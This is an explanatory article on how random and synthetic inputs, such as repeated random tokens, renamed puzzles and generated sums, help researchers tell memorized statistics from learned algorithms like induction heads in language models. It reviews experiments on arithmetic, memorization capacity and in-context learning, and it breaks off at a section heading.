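# Using random and synthetic inputs to separate learned algorithms from memorized statistics

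## What a changed input can show about how a model gets its answers

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. It can answer questions, add numbers, solve puzzles and write computer code, but a correct answer alone doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The model may have learned a general procedure, or its training text may have contained the answer or something close to it. We know how a pocket calculator adds because an engineer designed its circuit, but the part of a language model that adds formed during training. The training text is usually secret and always too large to read, so it is hard to check whether the answer was in it.

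Researchers change the input by giving the model strings of random tokens, invented words, old puzzles with new names, or problems that a program has just generated, and then check whether it still answers correctly. The method takes few resources and works even on models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, but it is easy to read too much into the result.

### The terms

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a number such as 147 may be one token or three. The model is trained to predict the next token. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. The logarithm of that probability is called the log-probability. Summed over a text, it measures how well the model predicted the text. In base 2 with the sign reversed, this sum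 is also the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. One type, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. A model can also do a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, calls this in-context learning.

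A learned algorithm is a procedure inside the model that gives correct outputs across a class of inputs, including ones absent from training. Memorized statistics are training text the model has stored, or frequencies and associations from that text. They give correct outputs only on inputs like those in the training data.

A model may also generalize by similarity to stored examples, which falls between memorizing answers and learning an algorithm. For example, a model that has stored 47 + 38 = 85 and 47 + 40 = 87 could answer 86 for 47 + 39 without carrying a digit. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls this middle ground "comprehension", meaning learned associations that still hold when a question is paraphrased but involve no step-by-step search. The paper argues that accuracy figures cannot distinguish comprehension from either memorization or reasoning.

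An experiment on binary addition shows how hard it is to tell whether a model computes an answer or estimates it from similar examples. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a small transformer from scratch on three quarters of the 16,384 sums of two numbers between 0 and 127. In fewer than 50 passes through the data, it was getting practically all of the remaining quarter right. This rules out a plain lookup table, but the model could still have relied on similarity, since a sum withheld at random nearly always has close neighbors in the training set. Maltoni and Ferrara therefore withheld a solid block, every sum in which both numbers lay between 32 and 95. Accuracy on the block was 93.7%, against 100% for sums withheld at random. When they withheld sums that looked alike as strings of digits but had scattered values, accuracy stayed at 100%. They conclude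 that the network turns the digits into magnitudes and interpolates between those, rather than carrying bit by bit. This seems a fair reading of the drop, although 93.7% is high for a model that only interpolates, given that the block contained a quarter of all sums.

*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a different mixture, in which models learn small mappings from a few input digits to one output digit, starting with the easiest. In multi-digit multiplication, the models quickly master the first and last digits of the answer but struggle with the middle ones. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can get that digit right for every input without doing the full multiplication.

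### Four ways to change an input

Natural data are text or tasks as people produce them, which the model is meant to work on. A synthetic probe is a test input generated by a random or rule-based process, so that its answer cannot have come from training text. Most probes are made with four operations, alone or in combination.

| Operation | What the tester does | What it keeps | What it destroys |
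|---|---|---|---|
| Draw at random | Picks tokens, numbers or labels by chance | Length, vocabulary, and any pattern the tester then adds on purpose, such as an exact repeat | Meaning, grammar, and the natural imbalance between common and rare items |
| Shuffle | Puts existing items into a new random order | The items themselves and how often each occurs | Order, and whatever depended on it |
| Rename | Replaces meaningful names with invented or random ones | The logical structure and the solution | The associations that came with the old names |
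| Generate | Runs a program that writes new items and computes their answers | The type of task and its rules, at a difficulty the tester sets | Any match with a particular stored item |

Testers who rename parts of a test item or generate a new one often want a matched twin, a version with the same structure and difficulty but different wording, names or numbers. Difficulty is harder to match than structure, because an invented name may break into more tokens than the familiar one it replaces, and a program may generate larger numbers than a human author would have chosen.

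Generating new items also leaves the type of task familiar. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three math word problems of a certain style and another that has seen ten thousand. The second model may need little more than pattern completion to solve a new problem in that style. Generating items protects against contamination in the narrow sense, where the test items or their answers are in the training data, but much less against long practice on the same kind of item.

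### Three imaginary models that add

The basic test compares a model's accuracy on natural items with its accuracy on changed ones. A model that depends on stored answers has none for the changed items, so its accuracy on them should fall toward chance. A model that uses a general procedure should score about the same on both.

Suppose the task is to add two numbers between 10 and 99, which gives 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs. Some sums appear in text more often than others, so suppose the 2,000 most common pairs make up 90% of the items on a natural test. Now consider three models. The lookup model has memorized only those 2,000 sums. The carrying model uses the procedure taught in school and applies it correctly 90% of the time, whatever the numbers. The misreading model uses the same procedure but often misreads numbers that were rare in its training text, so it gets 97% of the common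 pairs right and 27% of the others.

| Model | 2,000 common pairs | 6,100 other pairs | Natural test | Uniformly random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 100% | 0% | 90% | about 25% |
| Carrying | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Misreading | 97% | 27% | 90% | about 44% |

All three models score 90% on the natural test, and no amount of extra natural data would separate them, but random pairs do. The lookup model is right only when a random pair is one of its 2,000 entries, which happens 2,000 times in 8,100. The carrying model still scores 90%.

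The misreading model has not memorized any sums. It adds correctly whenever it reads the numbers correctly, but it misreads random inputs more often than natural ones. Its natural score is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 27%, or 90%, and its random score is (2,000 × 97% + 6,100 × 27%) / 8,100, or about 44%. A researcher with only those two scores might well attribute the 46-point drop to memorization. A drop shows that something in the model's performance depended on what the change removed, but it does not prove memorization, and finding out what was removed takes further work.

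The two models in this example are easy to tell apart. On the 6,100 less common pairs, the lookup model scores 0% and the misreading model scores 27%. Guessing would score about 1%, because there are 179 possible sums and even the most common, 109, is correct for only 90 pairs. The models' errors also differ, since a model that misreads 83 as 88 will return the correct sum of the wrong numbers. The tester can also ask the model to repeat the two numbers before adding them, to check whether it misread them.

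*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. The carrying procedure is the same as in base 10, but the familiar answers are wrong. A model might fail because it doesn't understand what base 9 is, so the paper also tested whether it could name the number that follows a given one in each base. If a model passes that check but gets the sums wrong, the problem is with its addition.

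### The same comparison on real models

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, made a comparison close to the imaginary one. They used GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion weights whose training text, the Pile, is public. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, then compared the model's accuracy on sums and products whose first number was among the most frequent 10% with its accuracy on those whose first number was among the least frequent 10%. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 88.2% of additions correctly, and the gap between frequent and infrequent numbers was 16.8 percentage points. For multiplication, the accuracy was 35.9% and the gap was 77.6 points. The model was over 20 points more accurate on products with 24 than on products with 23. Even the infrequent numbers appeared in the Pile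 on the order of millions of times.

Razeghi and colleagues take the gaps as a sign that the model does not reason robustly, which is hard to deny. It is less clear whether the model recalls stored answers, because the misreading model would also produce a frequency gap. Frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply by any method (though this does not explain the gap between 23 and 24). When they counted how often the first number occurred near the correct answer, the gap widened to 21.9 points for addition and 89.9 for multiplication, which is some evidence of stored associations, but not conclusive.

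Searching the training text for the test items is the more direct approach. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 addition problems and found 17 of them. Exact copies can therefore account for very few of its correct answers, although a search for particular strings would miss a sum laid out in a table or column.

Easy addition is no longer much use as a test. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that four open models, including Meta's LLaMA 3 and Google's Gemma 2, score between 98.5% and 100% on simple sums, and finds separate internal pathways for separate digit positions. That looks more like a procedure than a lookup table. But *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024), which examined a smaller Gemma model on sums of varying length, found no single general rule. A high score at one length is therefore weak evidence about the method the model uses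 at another.

### Training on pure noise

All the changes described so far happen after training, but researchers can also randomize the training data. If nothing in that data follows a rule, the model must have memorized whatever it gets right about it.

The precursor to this work tested image classifiers. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels in standard photograph collections with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck", and left the networks and training settings unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, an Inception network fitted the random labels perfectly but scored 9.78% on new images, about chance. With the true labels, the same network also fitted its training data perfectly, but it scored about 86% on new images. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a network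 reached 95.2% training accuracy on a million random labels drawn from a thousand categories. The networks also fitted the training data when the pixels were scrambled or the images were replaced with noise.

Performance on training data is therefore no evidence that a network has learned a rule. The experiment does not show that the network trained on true labels only memorized them, since memorization alone would not explain its 86% accuracy on new images. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, training accuracy remained perfect, while accuracy on new images declined steadily as the share of random labels grew. The network learned the remaining pattern and also memorized the exceptions, so one set of weights can hold both.

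Researchers have not yet explained why networks with so much room for memorizing generalize at all. Classical learning theory guarantees good generalization for classes of models too limited to fit arbitrary data, but these networks can fit arbitrary data. Newer explanations say that training favors simple solutions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that these explanations lack a theorem connecting that kind of simplicity to success on new data.

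Maltoni and Ferrara ran a similar control on their binary sums by pairing each input with a random output. After 1,000 passes, the model had reached 87.8% on the training set but had not improved on withheld items. It had learned real addition in fewer than 50 passes. The rule was far easier to learn than the random pairings here, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor.

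Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings to measure memorization. They note that a model can produce a string without having stored it, for example by working out the answer to a sum. They therefore divide the information a model holds about its training data into generalization, which is information about the process that produced the data, and unintended memorization, which is additional information about the particular dataset. When tokens are drawn uniformly at random, the process has no patterns to learn, so the generalization part is zero.

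Each token comes from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carries 11 bits. A string of 64 tokens carries 704 bits, and a dataset of N strings carries 704 × N. The experimenters add up the negative log-probabilities that the trained model assigns to the strings, which gives the number of bits still needed to write them down with the model's help. They subtract this from the total, and the difference is what the model has memorized. As they enlarged the dataset, this amount rose and then levelled off at what they took to be the model's capacity. For GPT-style models, that was about 3.6 bits per parameter (adjustable weight). A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. Doubling the numerical precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

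With real text, by contrast, memorization of individual samples fell once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, and performance on unseen text improved. With the largest deduplicated datasets, the model reproduced passages from its training set no more often than passages it had never seen. Morris and colleagues attribute all successful reproduction at that point to generalization.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, followed the same general method with random labels and obtained a much lower capacity figure, 0.785 bits per parameter. The two results need not conflict. Song and Ye's networks had roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, against 80,000 to nearly 7 million in the capacity measurements by Morris and colleagues. Song and Ye trained with dropout, which disables a random part of the network at each step, and with strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking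 the weights; both work against exact storage. They also counted only the label of each example, just under 7 bits, though the network had to tell four random input tokens apart to know which label to give. Both teams measured what a training run achieved, so both figures are lower bounds on capacity.

Other estimates fall between these or below them. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for random facts in their larger datasets. They also showed that when the training settings are less well tuned, the required network size grows much faster with the number of facts. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for random binary strings. It is probably best to treat 3.6 bits per parameter as the result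 of one training recipe rather than a general constant.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that training on random strings can teach a model a reusable way of storing strings, though nothing that would predict an unseen one. When they replaced all the strings with new random ones partway through training, accuracy immediately fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. Their largest one-layer model could store some new strings after seeing them once. Image classifiers trained on random labels show a related effect. According to *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), they still learn properties of the images, which sometimes helps and sometimes hurts when they later train on real labels.

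In the addition example, GPT-J has enough capacity to store every two-digit sum. A complete table of the 8,100 sums contains about 61,000 bits, which even at Song and Ye's low rate would fit into fewer than 80,000 of the model's six billion parameters. A high score on random two-digit pairs rules out a table of only the 2,000 most common sums, but not a table of all 8,100, and a web-sized training text may well contain them all. There are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any model could store.

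## Repeated random tokens and the discovery of induction heads

Random token sequences rule out a lookup table even more firmly than ten-digit sums do, since 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 3 × 10^117 sequences. A model normally can't predict how such a sequence continues, because the next token is also random. But if the tester follows the sequence with an exact copy, the model can predict the second half by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and repeating the token that followed it.

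Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, have used sequences of repeated random tokens since 2021 to find the attention heads that copy earlier tokens. This is perhaps the clearest case of synthetic input revealing a learned algorithm in a language model. It is harder to say what the same heads do with ordinary text.

### What the copy makes predictable

A model's loss on a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave that token. If all 50,000 tokens are equally likely, the lowest possible average loss is ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats, which a model achieves by giving each token a probability of 1/50,000. A real model does worse in the first half of the sequence because it was trained on ordinary text and gives many tokens probabilities far below 1/50,000.

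The loss stays high for the first token of the copy, since nothing in the input marks the start of the repeat. From the second token on, a perfect copier's loss is close to zero. Over 25 random tokens and their copy, its total loss is about 26 × 10.82 = 281 nats, compared with 50 × 10.82 = 541 for an ideal guesser that cannot copy. Matching a single token is nearly always enough to find the right place to copy from. Twenty-five tokens make 300 pairs, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of being the same token, so only about 0.6% of the original 25-token sequences contain a duplicate.

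Copying is harder to distinguish from other methods in natural text. A model that completes a name for the second time may be copying it, but it may also know the name from training. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) found a third possibility in small transformers. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 attention heads mostly copied, but they relied on memorized statistics to do so. They attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one and made the model more likely to predict them. In effect, such a head stores a table of which tokens go together, with about 2.5 billion entries compressed into far fewer weights. Because of this compression, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote the erroneous "keep … in bay".

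On ordinary text, a head that relies on a memorized table of likely next tokens can easily be mistaken for a general copier. The table doesn't help on random tokens, because the true next token is no more plausible than any other.

### The two-head circuit

At each position in a text, a transformer holds a vector that begins as a representation of the token there, and every layer adds to it. An attention head computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at each position so far. The head gives most of its attention to the positions whose keys best match the query, then adds information from those positions to the vector at the current one.

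Suppose the text contains A, then B, and later A again. To predict B, a head at the second A has to find the position of B, which it can recognize only by the A in front of it. In the first layer, however, the key at that position holds information about B alone. The two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied solve this with two heads:

1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and writes down what it finds. The vector at B now also records that A came before.
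2. A head in the second layer computes its keys from that record. At the second A, its query matches the key at B.
3. The same head reads the token at B and raises the probability that B comes next.

The second head is the induction head. It applies the same rule whatever A and B are, so it should work on tokens that have never occurred together. Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model on a random sequence repeated three times, and the heads attended to the tokens the account predicted. When an induction head finds no earlier occurrence, it attends to a special token at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

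They also checked the weights directly. If the account is right, one set of weights in the induction head should favor matches between identical tokens, and another should turn an attended token into a prediction of that same token. Both properties show up as positive eigenvalues of the corresponding matrices, and every induction head in the model had strongly positive values for both. This check uses no input, so it does not depend on random tokens being a fair test.

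Models learn this rule from text that contains no random sequences. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) investigated why by training small models on a billion tokens of web text and varying how often pairs of tokens recurred. Induction heads did not form when the model processed 16 or fewer tokens at a time, or when only 30% of the training passages contained a repeated pair. Although the rule applies to any tokens, a model learns it only if its training text has enough repetition for copying to improve its predictions.

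### Scoring a head

Working out an algorithm from the weights is practical only for very small models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters, so it defined an induction head by its behavior on repeated random tokens. Such a head must have two properties, prefix matching and copying, each measured by a score.

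The prefix-matching score is the average attention a head pays to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current one. For a sequence of n tokens followed by one copy, Aoyama and colleagues write it, in slightly different notation, as

score = (1/n) × Σ a(i, i − n + 1), summed over i from n + 1 to 2n,

where a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. The previous occurrence is n positions back, and the token after it is n − 1 positions back.

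In this example, the five tokens "fig under 83 ox blue" appear twice in a row, so n = 5 and the second copy occupies positions 6 to 10. The attention values below are invented.

| Current position | Current token | Position that counts | Token there | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | fig | 2 | under | 0.9 |
| 7 | under | 3 | 83 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 83 | 4 | ox | 0.9 |
| 9 | ox | 5 | blue | 0.7 |
| 10 | blue | 6 | fig | 0.2 |

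The attention values add up to 3.5, which gives a score of 0.7. A head that attended to the earlier copy of the current token, from "fig" at position 6 back to "fig" at position 1, would score close to zero. A head that spread its attention evenly over all tokens up to that point would score 0.13. With 50 tokens, the length Aoyama and colleagues used, evenly spread attention would score 0.014, so longer sequences make the test more discriminating. Olsson and colleagues drew 25 tokens, leaving out the most and least common tokens, repeated them four times, and counted attention to any of the earlier copies.

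Accounts of this score differ on which token the head attends to. The definition in Olsson and colleagues' paper now refers to earlier tokens that "were followed by" the current one, which taken literally means the token before the earlier A. That wording comes from a September 2022 correction that appears to be a mistake. In the paper's next sentence, the head attends to the token that induction would predict, which is B. The formula above also picks out B, and the two-head circuit works only if the head attends to B.

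The copying score measures how a head's output affects the model's prediction. The experimenters calculate how much the output would raise each token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, if it went straight to the end of the network. They then compare the rise for the attended token with the rise for all the tokens in the sample. A score of 1 means that the head raises only the attended token's logit, and −1 means that it raises only the logits of other tokens. The score leaves out any effect the head has through later layers.

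Minor details of the random input can affect the scores. Olsson and colleagues found that some heads that matched prefixes in real text scored anomalously low when the random sequence lacked a special token marking its start. They had mistakenly left this token out of their copying test.

### From random tokens to ordinary text

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads do more than copy repeated random tokens and might account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning on natural text as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, this drop grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared during the same period. One-layer models showed neither change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that each key could include information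 about the preceding token, in-context learning improved in one-layer models too.

The new copying was also visible in ordinary prose, where it caused some errors. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing later appearances of "Dursley". They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

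In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models, and they described the evidence there as correlational. They also warned that some other mechanism might form at the same time and cause part of the improvement.

The two papers also use the term "induction head" differently. For Elhage and colleagues, an induction head is part of a mechanism, the two-head circuit found in a small model. Olsson and colleagues define it by behavior, as any head that scores well on repeated random tokens, however it does so. The circuit produces this behavior, but other mechanisms could too, so a high score doesn't establish that the circuit is present. Olsson and colleagues report signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. In that mechanism, the first head finds the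 earlier A and passes on its position, and the second head attends to the token right after it.

The simple two-head circuit does not fully explain induction heads, even in two-layer models. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that replacing an induction head's attention with an idealized version that responded only to exact matches of one token recovered about 65% of the loss difference that removing the head would have caused. Letting the idealized head match two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. A stricter test on a two-layer model scrambled every input to the induction heads except those in the simple two-head circuit, and only 35% of the heads' benefit remained. A high-scoring head in a model with billions of parameters may well not work in the textbook way.

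A high score also doesn't show what a head normally does. Repeated random tokens have no grammar, topic or meaning, so a head that usually responds to all of these may fall back on induction because the exact repeat is the only useful pattern in the input. Olsson and colleagues give examples of heads that pass the test and also do something more elaborate. The three examples below come from their 13-billion-parameter model.

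| What the head does in meaningful text | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies repeated text literally | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Follows a sentence across English, French and German | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Matches items by category | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The translation head attends to the word in an earlier language that corresponds to the next word of the translation, even where the word order differs. The category head worked on lists that labeled each pair of categories with a number, such as 0 for a month and an animal or 3 for a color and a fruit. At "January bird", it attended mainly to an earlier "April fish" rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. Across a range of such lists, about 65% of its attention went to the right places. Both heads have higher prefix-matching scores than the literal copier, so the score does not measure how much of a head's ordinary work is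 literal copying. The translation head does differ in having a low copying score, which may be because later layers have to process its output before it becomes a prediction.

"Fallback" may be the wrong word for this. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads perform a general operation: they find something similar and continue by analogy. Exact copying is a special case of this, just as translating English into English is copying. If so, the heads do the same thing on both kinds of input. We can't use the scores to tell which explanation is right, because both predict perfect copying on a repeated random sequence.

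The random-token test can put heads with different roles in the same class. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the smallest version of GPT-2 should answer "Mary". Some of its heads, known as name movers, copy a name from earlier in the sentence into the prediction. Others, known as induction heads, respond to the second "John", and their output helps keep the name movers from copying that name. Two of the name movers and two of the induction heads are in the top 10% of the model's heads on both the copying and the prefix-matching scores, so the test puts all four in one class.

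### Two routes for copying

Researchers can use repeated random tokens to find the heads that copy meaningless text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also need those heads to copy meaningful text, using four open models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. They took the idea of two routes from research on reading, which describes one route from letters to sounds and another directly to the meaning of a word. Some patients with damage to the first route read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

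Feucht and colleagues identified heads by intervening in the model instead of relying on attention alone. They ran the model on a repeated random sequence and recorded each head's output. Then they changed the first half of the sequence so that there was nothing to copy, and ran the model again, inserting the recorded output of one head at a time. A head's token-copying score is how much this raises the probability of the correct next token.

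For a second score, they ended the repeated sequence with a word or name of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They then measured how much a head, acting just before the word began, raised the probability of the word's second token. A head that does this probably carries information about the whole word. The heads that scored highest on this measure (concept heads) were mostly different from those that scored highest on the first (token heads). Token heads tended to attend to the next token, and concept heads to the last token of the coming word. As a control, they looked for heads that promoted the second of two random tokens, and found effects at least three times smaller.

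They then disabled the top heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with average values. In each task, the model saw a list of ten words and had to complete a second list with their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. The results below are for Meta's Llama-2-7b.

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
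| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Largely unaffected | Drops |

Two of the other models behaved similarly. In the fourth, Pythia-6.9b, the effect of removing the token heads was less clear. When the experimenters used only single-token words, the two routes were still distinct, but less sharply.

Feucht and colleagues also asked models with disabled token heads to copy whole sentences. Llama-2-7b, with 32 token heads disabled out of 1,024 heads in all, began to paraphrase. It reproduced a sentence about a poet's "fiery orb" with the clauses reordered, a preposition changed and an aside missing. Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote a one-line expression that does the same thing. These are selected examples, and the researchers chose to disable 32 heads because that showed the effect without stopping the copying altogether. Still, the examples are hard to explain unless the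 model has a second way to copy that works on meaning.

A model cannot use this second route on random tokens, so the test isolates token-by-token copying well, but it is a poor measure of how much the model depends on such copying in meaningful text. Conversely, an experimenter who disabled the token heads and tested only English words would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the heads did nothing.

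Feucht and colleagues also changed how they drew their random tokens, shuffling a real document instead of sampling uniformly from the vocabulary. Some tokens in a model's vocabulary hardly ever occurred in training, so with uniform sampling, a failure to copy might only mean that the model represents a rare token poorly. Whether whole models copy common and rare tokens equally well is a separate question.

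### Training a model not to copy

Disabling heads shows what a finished model relies on, but not whether it needed those heads to develop its other abilities. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, tried to prevent the heads from forming. They trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same 40 billion tokens. One was trained normally. They named the other Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text, and ignored its loss on any token that completed a pair already present in the same passage. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, though they remained in the model's input.

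On repeated random sequences, Hapax was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model. The two models also differed significantly on 24 tasks whose answer was in the prompt, and Hapax did worse on 23 of them. In more abstract tasks, a model sees a few examples and has to produce something new, such as the capital of another country. Hapax did better on 13 of the 21 abstract tasks with a significant difference.

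The differences behind that count were large in both directions. With Hapax, scores rose from 29.6% to 42.3% on capitals and from 54.6% to 78.8% on past tenses, but fell from 64.1% to 15.8% on judging sentiment and from 34.5% to 7.4% on classifying news. The last two tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appeared among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed such examples, Hapax was ahead on 24 of 25 tasks. The ordinary model's advantage seems to have come partly from copying labels from the prompt.

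The experiment also casts doubt on the measure Olsson and colleagues used, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. This drop was much smaller in Hapax, even though its abstract abilities had held up. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that induction could not predict, the drop was slightly larger in Hapax than in the ordinary model, and it grew gradually during training. The abrupt improvement reported in 2022 may therefore have been mostly an improvement at repeating earlier text.

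The Hapax results do not rule out a role for induction heads in abstract in-context learning. Hapax retained about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy on random repeats and still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones. A stricter version also ignored pairs that closely resembled an earlier pair, and its accuracy on random repeats fell by 89%. It did worse than the ordinary model on 18 of 24 abstract tasks, although it beat both other models on nearly all the translation tasks. But the stricter rule excluded 52.5% of the tokens, so either the lost copying or the lost training signal could explain the worse results on abstract tasks.

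Results from trained models also suggest that induction heads matter. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova disabled a small number of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32%, to nearly the level of guessing. This is compatible with Hapax, since a model may come to depend on a component that it could have learned to do without. The disabled heads may also have had other functions, as the translation and category heads do, and losing those functions may have caused the drop.

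### Measuring heads on natural text

Researchers can also look for context-dependent computation in ordinary text, without using random tokens. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measures each head's average attention from one kind of token to another over a large body of text. It calls this average the head's mean field and uses it to predict what the head would output in a given passage if word order and everything else particular to that passage had no effect. The difference between this prediction and the head's real output measures how much the head is responding to the specific context.

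Adler and colleagues came close to separating memorized statistics from a learned algorithm on natural data. They replaced the attention in partly trained Pythia models with the averages, for the 1,000 most frequent tokens. For roughly the first hundred training steps, the replacement barely hurt performance, though the models' loss had already fallen by more than three nats. What the models had learned by then depended on which tokens were present, not on their order. From about step 128 the replacement hurt performance sharply more, and the effect kept growing through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form in these models. The timing was the same for models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

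Averaging over natural text could understate the contribution of induction heads, because they act only when something repeats. But the Hapax figures suggest that repetition is not rare, with nearly a third of tokens completing a pair from earlier in the same passage. When Adler and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 by their average deviation on ordinary text, the heads already known for in-context learning clustered near the top. Heads that track position or content also ranked high, so a high rank does not identify an induction head.

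To study induction specifically, Adler and colleagues repeated a 128-token passage of real text. The improvement at the start of the copy therefore shows what the model could achieve on text it might actually encounter. But a real passage is partly predictable the first time, and the second time a model can use its meaning as well as copy it token by token, so the repeat does not isolate the rule that random tokens were meant to test.

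## Learning from examples made of random tokens and random labels

In-context learning usually requires more than copying a repeated passage. A user supplies a few examples of a task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and the model has to label the next review itself. There are two competing accounts of how it does this. Olsson and colleagues describe an abstract form of copying, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B after the next A, "regardless of what A and B are". *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) links the benefit of examples to memorization, because examples from a published dataset help a model recall other items from that dataset.

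### Random, flipped and unrelated labels

The earliest tests changed only the labels of the examples. Consider two idealized models on a task with two labels. One can already tell good reviews from bad ones and ignores the labels in the prompt. The other cannot do this without examples, but perfectly learns whatever rule connects the examples to their labels. Scored against the true labels, or against the words that stand in for them, the two models get the following results.

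| Labels in the examples | Knows the task, ignores the labels | Learns the rule from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 100% | 50% |
| Flipped | 100% | 0% |
| Unrelated words, such as "foo" and "bar" | 50% (guessing) | 100% |

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, assigned the examples' labels at random and found that models often classified about as well as with correct labels. The examples seemed to cue a task the model had already learned rather than teach it a new one. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, flipped the labels or replaced them with unrelated words. Small models kept to the labels' usual meanings, while large ones could follow flipped labels and learn unrelated ones.

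Later work has narrowed the 2022 result. Golchin and colleagues list three papers showing that random labels hurt some models on some tasks. One of them, by Kossen, Rainforth and Gal (2023), concludes that models learn the relationship between inputs and labels from the examples, though not in the way a conventional learning algorithm would. So most real models probably rely on both learning from the examples and recall. But all these experiments used real texts, which the model may have seen in training, so they can't rule out recall.

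### Measuring recall in GPT-4

Golchin and colleagues measured recall directly. They split each item from four classification datasets into two pieces, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the first piece and the label, and asked for the second piece. They counted an exact or nearly exact completion as memorized. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 completed between 11% and 16.5% of the items, depending on the dataset. It completed 18% to 63.5% with 25 or 50 examples, and 24% to 75% with 100 or 200. In three of the datasets, the examples raised recall almost as much without their labels.

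They then compared these figures with GPT-4's accuracy on the classification tasks. In the three datasets where examples improved accuracy, accuracy and memorization rose together, with correlations of 0.88, 0.91 and 1.00. In the fourth, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, examples did not help and the correlation was −0.30. GPT-4 was also more accurate on the items it had completed than on those it hadn't.

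The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each covers only five prompt sizes, from no examples to 200, and both quantities could rise with the number of examples for separate reasons. A model could also produce a correct completion without having memorized it. The dataset with the highest rate, 75%, consists of sentences such as "James asked Robert for a favor but he refused", each followed by a short restatement, in this case "Robert refused". After seeing a few such pairs, a model could work out the second sentence from the first and the label. The measure of memorization would then include some in-context learning.

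Golchin and colleagues also deliberately chose datasets that were in GPT-4's training data. Their results are a good reason to distrust gains on published benchmarks, but they don't show what a model can do with examples it has never seen.

### Six tasks, four of them random

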